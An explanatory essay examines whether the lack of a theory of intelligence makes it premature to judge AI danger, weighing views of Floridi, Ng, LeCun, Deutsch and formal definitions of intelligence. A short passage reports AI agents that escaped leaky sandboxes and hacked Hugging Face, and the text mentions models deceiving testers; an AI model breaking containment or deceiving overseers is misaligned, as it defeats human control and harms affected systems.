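# Is intelligence understood well enough to judge the danger of AI?

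## What is the argument that it is too early to judge AI danger?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or driving a car. Most of its recent progress comes from deep learning, in which developers train many-layered networks of adjustable numbers on data until the networks can perform a task. The language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are deep learning systems. Researchers, including the pioneers of deep learning, disagree about whether later systems could do harm on the scale of human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*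 (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun does not worry about it "at all".

Some critics of warnings about AI argue that nobody has a sound account of what intelligence is, so nobody can tell when machines will have it or how dangerous such machines would be. They often draw a comparison with atomic weapons, which they say no one could have discussed sensibly before nuclear physics existed.

### What the words mean

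General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar domains, as humans do. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans contrasts it with the abilities of calculators and databases, which outperform any person at arithmetic and remembering but can do nothing else. People have some broader ability, and dogs, chimpanzees and octopuses have it to a lesser degree.

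Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a machine with general intelligence at roughly human level or above, though definitions differ. Evans points out that engineers might build a machine with general intelligence no greater than a dog's. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in an essay on why experts disagree about the danger, instead discusses artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. The choice of definition affects the argument, because a person could reasonably expect Evans's machine soon and still think Nielsen's is a long way off.

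A theory of intelligence would explain what produces general intelligence and predict which systems will have it. Evans compares AI with the Apollo programme to show what is missing. The Apollo engineers had theories of gravity and rockets. They could model the pressure in the combustion chamber, and they knew what would happen if they made the rocket 25% bigger and how far away the Moon was. Nobody can make the corresponding calculations for a language model. People can still measure its capability, meaning what it can do, judged by its performance. For example, anyone can find out how strong a chess program is by having it play, without knowing why it plays well.

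"AI danger" includes misuse, where a person directs a capable system towards harm, and loss of control, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Nielsen's example of misuse is a member of a doomsday cult who asks for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. Either danger might lead to extinction, the most extreme in a range of outcomes that, for Nielsen, starts with catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument from missing theory mostly concerns loss of control to a machine that does not yet exist. It applies much less to misuse, since a system can help a criminal without having general intelligence.

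### The premises and the two conclusions

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody has an adequate theory of general intelligence.
2. People cannot soon build what they do not understand.
3. People cannot judge the danger of what they do not understand.
4. So general AI is far off (from 1 and 2).
5. So forecasts of its danger are premature (from 1 and 3).

Premise (1) describes the state of a science. Premise (2) is a generalisation about technology, and the physicist David Deutsch has defended a version of it. Premise (3) is about what a responsible forecast requires. Counterexamples to (2) from the history of engineering would not weaken (5), and showing that danger can be estimated without a theory would not weaken (4).

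How far off general AI is and whether we can judge its danger yet are also separate questions. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell and make the Earth uninhabitable, and that forecast isn't premature just because the event is very distant. In the first week of an outbreak of a new virus, the danger is already present, but nobody can yet say how many of the infected will die. A person can therefore think that general AI is a century away but its dangers are already fairly clear, or that it may arrive next year but nobody can say what it will do. Nielsen himself makes part of this point when he writes that superintelligence may be many decades away, and that this would not change the fundamental concerns about eventually building it.

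Critics have also challenged premise (1), or at least a picture that often comes with it. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander suspects that many people imagine two kinds of thing: dull algorithms that each do one task, and true intelligence, which is wonderful and whose secret some genius has yet to find. On that picture, it makes sense not to worry until the genius finds it. Alexander thinks the division between narrow and general AI is "a spook", useful as terminology but confusing when taken as a fact about the world. If he is right, there may be no single secret for a theory to reveal, and we could infer little from the lack of a theory about how far off general AI is.

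"Premature" is also ambiguous. It can mean that it is too early to estimate the danger, to work on preventing it, or to pass laws about it. Only the first meaning matches (5), and some people who use the word mean one of the others.

### Who has made the argument, and on what grounds

The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the clearest statement of the argument in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). He wrote that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", because "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it", partly since people have "very little understanding" of how their own brains and intelligence work. He concluded that any concern about superintelligence is "laughable". His argument starts from premise (1), relies on an unstated (2), and reaches (4) before (5). Floridi grants that if superintelligence appeared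 "we would be in deep trouble", and he never says that its danger is hard to judge. He dismisses the worry because he thinks the idea that it would appear is absurd, so whether his version succeeds depends on (2). He did take misuse seriously, and called it the real risk of digital technology.

Floridi also answered people who point to rising performance in place of a theory of intelligence. He argued that growth that looks exponential can flatten out, and borrowed a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 and calculated that turkeys would be as big as humans within 150 years. Breeders know roughly why turkeys get bigger and why they will stop. Without a comparable account of intelligence, we can't tell from a trend line where AI performance will level off, but the trend also gives no reason to expect that it will do so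 soon.

Evans, writing in 2024, starts from the same ignorance but draws a different conclusion. "We don't have a coherent theoretical model of what general intelligence really is", he says, nor does anyone know why language models work as well as they do or how much better they can get. He infers that the experts' estimates in both directions are instinctive. He compares the situation to an Apollo launch where people can see the rocket going up but do not know how far away the Moon is. On whether it will get there, he says "Maybe, yes!" He thus accepts (1) and something close to (5), but declines to assert (4). Evans does say he prefers to think that AI will turn into "just" more software, like earlier waves of automation.

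A bolder version of the argument is that the uncertainty is a reason for calm. Alexander reconstructs it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* in order to reject it. On this view, the base rate for things killing humanity is very low, so only a strong argument should move anyone away from a very low estimate, and amid so much uncertainty nobody has one. This reasoning does not depend on how soon general AI arrives.

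The computer scientist Michael Littman drew a narrower conclusion about safety research from the lack of understanding. In a 2015 interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he called serious study of AGI safety "in the absence of an understanding of AGI" futile, and compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He had no objection to raising awareness and scoping out possibilities, but he thought specific safety mechanisms were pointless. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that the cars are already on the road, since people use AI now and can work on its safety as it develops. They oppose the view they survey, and they sort sceptical arguments by the mistake they think each one makes, but they rightly put "too far off" and "we are unsure, thus don't worry" under separate headings.

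Andrew Ng's remark about Mars belongs under the first of those headings. Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, made it in an early 2015 interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation there might cause pollution and deaths in a few hundred years, he said, but working on it now would not be productive. Evil AI might likewise come in hundreds or thousands of years, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". His argument is that the danger is too distant in time. Nothing in the comparison suggests that it would be hard to understand, since people know a good deal about overcrowding.

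Ng said in the same interview that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was machine translation. Systems at the time had been trained on nearly all existing parallel English and Chinese text, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that humans learn by a very different method. His point is about missing techniques, and it supports his view that human-level AI was distant.

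A year later, Ng told a conference more briefly and bluntly that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In a 2019 interview, Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, Ng calls artificial intelligence "very poorly understood". This could be mistaken for premise (1), but he goes on to say that AI's main power is "automation on steroids" and has little to do with sentient robots, so his complaint is about the popular image of AI and not about the science. He repeats that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

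Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply to Ng's Mars comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting money and talent into more capable AI. According to the reply, a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is a good argument against Ng's advice about what to work on, but it isn't evidence against his estimate of how far off dangerous AI is.

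LeCun called the debate premature for a different reason. In October 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the Financial Times that debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. He said that human-level AI still required several "conceptual breakthroughs" and that regulating leading models then would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925. That June, in a remark to the BBC repeated in NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, he had asked how anyone in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he called safety a complicated engineering problem on which work could not yet start, since nobody had even "a good design" for a superintelligent system.

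LeCun thinks a design is missing. Requiring a design is less demanding than requiring a theory, because engineers can arrive at a working design by trial and error and explain it afterwards. A machine that learned as well as a cat would meet his condition for opening the debate, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

LeCun's other statements suggest that he doesn't accept premise (3) either. In the *Financial Times* interview he predicted that machines smarter than people "will be under our control". He told TIME that developers would hard-wire objectives that the system could not violate, and that the machine would have no wish to dominate, because that wish belongs to social species with hierarchies and does not come with intelligence. These may be good arguments, but they are forecasts about the danger of machines that, by his own account, nobody knows how to design. They are therefore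 premature if it is too early to argue that such machines would be dangerous.

More recently, LeCun has argued that human-level AI is still distant and that a recent AI failure came from poor engineering. Brown University (2026) reported his view in April that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. He said that for 70 years AI had always proved harder than people thought. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what their operators asked and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He was confident enough in this diagnosis to call such incidents "totally preventable".

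Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, uses the lack of understanding of intelligence as an argument against those who warn about AI. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". According to Jordan, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then copy it without limit and pool what the copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. If that is Hinton's reasoning, the lack of a theory of the brain seriously weakens it, but it does not weaken warnings based on measured capability, which require no view about brains.

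### Two uses of the atomic analogy

People on both sides appeal to the history of nuclear physics. Sceptics compare people who forecast the dangers of general AI to a natural philosopher in 1800, who had no notion of a nucleus and could have said nothing worthwhile about atomic weapons. Those who warn of the danger compare the present to the 1930s. An essay in UnHerd recalls that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction that made it possible. The essay calls the present "a Thirties moment" and compares LeCun to Rutherford. Evans rejects both comparisons. He argues that anyone who could compare AI to fission would know what to expect, and that "this isn't fission". The comparison with 1800 supports (5), that nobody can yet judge the danger. The comparison with 1933 is a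 reason to be less confident in (4), because an eminent expert misjudged how near a technology was. It does not show that anyone in 1933 could have calculated the danger. The UnHerd essay does not claim that it does, and argues only that a sensible layman at the time should have been uncertain, and a bit scared.

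## How well is intelligence understood?

According to premise (1), nobody has an adequate theory of general intelligence. Such a theory would explain intelligence, but most of the many accounts researchers have proposed only define or measure it. Doctors, for comparison, define a fever as a body temperature above about 38°C and measure it with a thermometer. To know why a patient has a fever, or who is likely to get one next, they also need an explanation, such as that infections prompt the immune system to raise the body's temperature.

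### A mathematical definition

Perhaps the most ambitious definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the complaint that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". They surveyed what psychologists and AI researchers had meant by the word and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the phrase into a formula:

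Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads.
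- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The definition admits only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so the coin game would need prizes that shrink from round to round.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Σ adds up the results over every such environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ is the agent's score.

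The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment, and it halves with each extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter let simple ones count most because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

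Suppose that there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and two agents.

| | 3-bit environment (weight 0.125) | 5-bit environment (weight 0.03125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 | 0.1 × 0.03125 = 0.0031 | 0.116 |
| Agent B | 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 | 0.9 × 0.03125 = 0.0281 | 0.091 |

Agent A wins, although B does far better in the more complex environment, because that environment is two bits more complex and so counts only a quarter as much. A more complex environment is not necessarily harder, since it might need a very long description and still give full reward to an agent that does nothing. Legg and Hutter discuss this case and deliberately base the weights on complexity.

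The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it collects reward in chess and almost nowhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how high a human would score. They wondered whether people might score not much above some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses.

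Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, even in principle. To find K, someone would have to check whether any program shorter than the best one known gives the same description. Some of those programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that do. Researchers can find short programs, but in general they can't be sure they have found the shortest. Legg and Hutter accept this, and compare intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely even though no set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random. Legg and Joel Veness later conceded, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), that the definition is "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly".

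K also depends on an arbitrary choice. A program's length varies with the programming language, so the definition must fix one idealised computer, called the reference machine. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. A hundred extra bits hardly matter in a description millions of bits long, but in Υ the number of bits is an exponent, so ten extra bits cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold. In the toy case, a machine that needed 5 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second would reverse the result, with B winning by 0.128 to 0.041.

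Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an arbitrary behaviour, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as anyone likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. They imagined an environment that acts normally while the agent follows that behaviour, but never gives it any reward again once it does anything else. They then chose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the sum. They concluded that the score, which Hutter had helped devise, is "entirely subjective".

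Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but using a natural one instead would require an agreed way to say which machines are natural, and nobody has found one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to pick the machine with the fewest internal states. That would make everyone's scores comparable, but it would not show that the chosen machine weights environments correctly.

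Even a perfect definition wouldn't explain how intelligence comes about. Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible Υ if it and the measure use the same reference machine. No computer can run AIXI, because it too depends on K. An exact description of an ideally intelligent agent has existed for more than 25 years, but engineers can't tell from it which of the machines they could build would be intelligent.

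### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a system's performance on tasks doesn't show how intelligent it is. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, he argued, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks, but it may still be helpless at a new one. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far it had to generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

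Two programs might reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. A test of playing strength would rank them equal, but Chollet would rate the first as much more intelligent if its developers had not built in knowledge of similar games. On this definition, generality is a matter of degree, which fits Scott Alexander's suspicion that there is no sharp line between narrow and general AI.

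Defining intelligence as efficient learning probably leaves something out. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The definition is also hard to apply to systems that have finished learning, such as language models, whose adjustable numbers usually stay fixed after release. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a related efficiency measure, the useful structure that a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. A system that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its current efficiency is zero, but it would be odd to conclude that it has no intelligence. The proposal therefore includes a separate quantity for the structure that a system already has.

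Chollet's formal version uses the same branch of mathematics as K, so nobody can compute it exactly either. Researchers instead test for efficient learning with puzzles such as the ARC-AGI series. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites a warning from ARC Prize, which runs the series, that even a near-perfect score on the latest version would not prove that a system has general intelligence.

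### Human tests for machines

Psychologists have tested human intelligence for more than a century, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts their methods to machines. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on which test scores rise and fall together. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, so an AGI would score 100%.

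| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, meaning that neither could keep learning from its recent experience. Users can work around this by giving a model a large amount of text to read afresh each time, or by letting it search for information. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them. Their website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

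Much of the criticism concerns the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would get nine points from those two abilities, and asks whether anything that retains no new information could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that a plain average lets strength in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Under another standard average, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, GPT-5 would get 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say that other weights could be reasonable and that a system could score 90% and still have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

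Other critics object to using human tests at all. The blog post *a bad definition of agi* imagines a machine made of four parts that are stupid separately but as clever as a person when connected. The machine would fail a test given with its parts disconnected, and the post compares this to how Hendrycks and colleagues test models without their search tools. The post also asks why they count search as a workaround but let a model reason in writing before it answers, which also uses a strength to make up for a weakness. This complaint is fair, because testers have to decide which tools count as part of the system, and the psychology of individual humans offers little guidance.

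*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable assessment. Psychologists fixed the list of abilities before anyone wanted to apply it to AI, so a developer cannot pass by choosing the subjects its model is best at. But the list covers many familiar subjects and does not require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions, the ability Chollet cares about most. A summary of the psychometric paper *Defining Intelligence* goes further, concluding that current methods of training and testing can be expected to produce "artificial achievement or expertise" rather than intelligence.

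These disagreements affect how people describe real systems. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no definition and no evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* sided with Huang. The consultancy's criteria, published a year earlier, require a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. Forrester admitted that what Astra learned "dies with the run". Such a system would still lack the long-term memory required by Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers warned that Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of its prompts. Better evidence could settle the dispute over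 prompts, but no experiment will resolve the others, because they are partly about which definition to use.

### What theory can predict about deep learning

Some researchers are trying to explain how trained networks come to work, however intelligence is defined. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about this search in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they describe present understanding as "primitive". Developers found most of their training methods by trial and error, and theory plays little part in their daily work.

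One problem is that deep learning works better than older theory can explain. Mathematicians had good guarantees for simple learning systems, including how much data a system needs to do well on cases it has not seen. Modern networks have so many adjustable numbers that those guarantees no longer explain their success. Researchers can record every number in a network at every step of training, but Simon and colleagues say the success is still hard to explain because the network, its data and the training procedure affect one another in complex ways that nobody can yet work out in full.

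They see progress in five areas. Researchers have found simplified networks whose whole course of learning they can calculate on paper. They have studied extreme cases, such as a network of infinite width, where the mathematics becomes easier. They have worked out how to adjust some training settings as models grow, so a developer can tune the learning rate (the size of each correction during training) on a small model and carry it over to a large one. They have noticed that quite different networks often develop similar internal representations. Finally, they have found simple laws that fit measurements of training, including scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power.

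Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. Kepler could predict where Mars would be without knowing about gravity, and developers can likewise predict a model's average error without knowing why the formula holds. Simon and colleagues still list explaining the scaling laws from first principles as an open problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that when a network accurately predicts the results of experiments, the prediction may reflect a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of the data. The same caution applies to predictions about networks themselves. If people do not know why a trend holds, they have little basis for saying where it will stop.

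*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a less hopeful account of present theory. It describes several patterns in deep learning that are regular enough to rely on. More computing power tends to improve performance, models retrained on new data tend to forget old data, and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. But the field has few theories that extrapolate reliably to conditions far from those already tested, and existing theory often cannot predict when a network will generalise or remain reliable. This is a serious gap for judging danger, because an accident is most likely to matter in a situation that nobody has tested.

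Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a trained network, such as which patterns of activity correspond to which concepts and how the network combines them to produce an answer. Simon and colleagues liken interpretability to biology and their own theory of training to physics, and they expect the two to help each other. An interpretability finding can support a prediction about the network examined, such as that suppressing a certain pattern will change certain answers. It cannot by itself show what a different network will learn, because researchers need a trained network before they can look inside.

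### What psychology and brain science add

Legg and Hutter point out that standard intelligence tests are among the most stable psychological tests and predict later academic performance well. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single quantity called the *g* factor. The *g* factor describes how people differ, but it doesn't identify the mechanism they have in common. The pattern also may not hold for machines. GPT-5, for example, got top marks in mathematics but could not form new memories, a combination that in a person would be a rare neurological condition.

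The human brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, but it is much harder to know how the brain works than to know that it does. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but they could not predict the worm's behavior from the map alone. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Ideas about neurons inspired the first artificial networks in the mid-twentieth century, and Simon and colleagues suggest that the principles behind artificial networks may now help to explain the brain.

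### Could anyone predict a system's abilities before training it?

An adequate theory of intelligence would let someone predict an AI system's abilities before training it, based on its planned network design, size, training data and computing budget.

If a planned model resembles earlier ones, developers can use a scaling law to estimate how well it will predict text on average, and they can choose sensible training settings. Benedict Evans's comparison with the Apollo programme is therefore slightly too pessimistic, because developers have some idea what will happen if they make a model 25% bigger. But nobody can derive from a model's average error whether it will be able to prove a new theorem, find a flaw in a bank's software or deceive the people testing it. Developers can make educated guesses, which may be good, but these come from experience with similar models and not from an explanation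 of intelligence.

The definitions do not help here. Those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues require a working system to test, and Legg and Hutter's formula requires a full account of how the agent behaves, which is what the company wants to find out. Physicists eventually estimated the critical mass of uranium, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, before anyone had assembled that much. There is no comparable calculation for when a network acquires a dangerous ability.

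Premise (1) is therefore true if an adequate theory has to predict abilities in advance, but false if it means that people know nothing useful about how these systems learn. Even the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for may not predict specific abilities, because they want to predict the broad, average behaviour of networks and accept that they will miss much of the detail. Someone judging the danger of a particular system may need to know about one specific ability.

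## Does the lack of a theory mean that general AI is far off?

Nobody has a theory that predicts which systems will have general intelligence. For this to mean that general AI is far off, premise (2) must also be true: people cannot soon build what they do not understand. David Deutsch defends something close to that premise. Other critics argue that, however well people understand intelligence, machines will never match the human mind or cannot learn to do so from data. Yann LeCun and some other AI researchers hold only that present methods lack an important idea.

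### Deutsch's case for theory first

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, argues in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" (shortened version in Oxford Martin School, 2012) that general AI must be possible. His reason is that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object as accurately as anyone likes. Deutsch calls this the universality of computation and says it follows from the laws of physics. Brains are physical objects, so some program could do whatever a brain does. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about the essay, argues more briefly that if a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too.

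Knowing that such a program exists does not help anyone write it. Deutsch thinks the distinctive human ability is creating new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that nobody can derive an explanation from data alone. For example, he saw on thousands of days, without exception, that the year began with 19, but he expected the change to 20 because he knew how calendars work.

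A programmer can state in advance the right output for every temperature that a conversion program might be given, but nobody can do this for a program meant to create new explanations of, say, dark matter (the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity), because anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have created them. Deutsch concludes that before writing such a program, someone must work out what creativity consists of. He regards this as a problem for philosophy, and wrote that research on AGI had made "no progress whatever" on it in six decades.

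Deutsch argued in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that to build an AGI, developers will have to drop the technique of "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it". Deep learning uses this technique. He pointed to chess programs, which have improved by narrowing their search to moves that are likely to win. An AGI could also decide to play for an interesting position, or invent a different game.

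Contributors to *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of the 2012 essay, questioned whether a programmer needs to specify the answers. One suggested that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter, work out what each implies and discard those that conflict with observations. Its programmers would need a way to recognise bad explanations, but no list of good ones. "Creativity is just search", this contributor wrote. Another replied that this was like saying dark matter is "just physics". There are far too many possible hypotheses to check at random, and nobody in the discussion had a method for finding the promising ones. The second contributor seems right, but the method might come from engineers trying things out rather than from philosophers.

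Evolution is a bigger problem for Deutsch. Natural selection produced creative people without any theory of creativity, so a theory can't be necessary. Deutsch himself calls human evolution "the only known case of thought starting up anywhere in the universe". When he considers whether programmers could evolve an AGI in a virtual environment, his main objection is that nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. In 2012 he had also objected that deciding which programs were getting closer would require a judge that could already think. Biological evolution had no such judge. But it took billions of years, so it doesn't show that AGI could be developed quickly without a theory.

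Even if Deutsch is right that general AI needs a theory, it might not be far off, as he acknowledges. He argues that humans are creative and apes are not, so the information for how to achieve creativity must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. A contributor to the online discussion replied that intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The fourth could be small but useless without the others. If so, how much work remains depends on how many of the other three components AI already has.

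Deutsch also rejects conclusion (5), that it is too early to judge the danger. He writes that AGIs "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are", and that societies will avoid a robot apocalypse by giving AGIs full human rights.

### What would change Deutsch's mind

In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from 2025, Deutsch said that language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed. He expected them to get better, but in a direction "almost the opposite" of AGI. When one of the hosts asked what a sign of AGI would be, he said it would be a book or paper, not anything in a machine. The book or paper would explain what general intelligence is and what property makes a program an AGI. He wished there were enough progress towards such a theory to estimate whether the rest would be fast or slow.

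He therefore gives no date. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, with "no sign of its being imminent". But if only a theory counts as a sign, the absence of signs just restates premise (1) and adds no further evidence that general AI is far off.

Deutsch also accepted a different kind of evidence in 2025. Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that on 24 September he joined an event in Berlin by live link from Oxford to talk to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman described a future model, GPT-8, that had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. The model could also explain how it had done so and why it had chosen the problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* quotes his further condition that the result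 "still just looked like a language model output". When asked whether that would be AGI, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

This is hard to reconcile with his answer on the podcast. If GPT-8 could pass, developers could build an AGI by training a language model, before anyone had published a theory of general intelligence. Deutsch may well think that this will never happen, but he has said what would persuade him that it had. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post that applies Deutsch's ideas to language models, is more definite. It says that AGI "will not sneak up on us", because nobody can program creativity until people understand it.

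The choice of problem is an essential part of Deutsch's test. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his view that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but Deutsch could reply that people had posed those problems. Windows Central objects that a model might solve quantum gravity and still not be good across a wide range of subjects. A system could therefore pass Deutsch's test without meeting the usual definition of AGI.

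### Abduction and complex systems

The computer scientist Erik Larson reached a similar view of present methods in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by distinguishing three kinds of inference. In deduction, a person applies a rule to a case: shops here close on Sundays and today is Sunday, so the bakery is shut. In induction, a person generalises from cases: the bakery has been shut every Sunday so far, so it will be shut every Sunday in future. In abduction, a person guesses at an explanation for a surprising fact: the bakery is shut on a Tuesday, so perhaps the baker is ill.

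Larson argues that early AI programs relied on deduction and that machine learning relies on induction. Neither is abduction, which people use all the time to make sense of what they see and hear, and which nobody knows how to program. He disputes the belief that general AI is inevitable, but he does not say it is impossible, and he treats its future as a scientific unknown.

Larson is probably right that nobody has a good theory of abduction, but a system trained by induction might still learn to do it. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors in predicting data, but this does not determine what the network can then do with a new case. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next word in medical case reports. Symptoms usually come before the diagnosis, so the network would make fewer errors if it could infer diseases from symptoms, and training would push it towards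 doing so. A real network might instead recall similar reports. Researchers can check by testing it on cases whose explanation does not appear in the training data.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, defend the stronger conclusion that general AI will never exist in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and the body around it. Like the weather or an economy, such a system keeps changing in ways that no mathematical model can adequately predict. They conclude that no computer can have human intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models.

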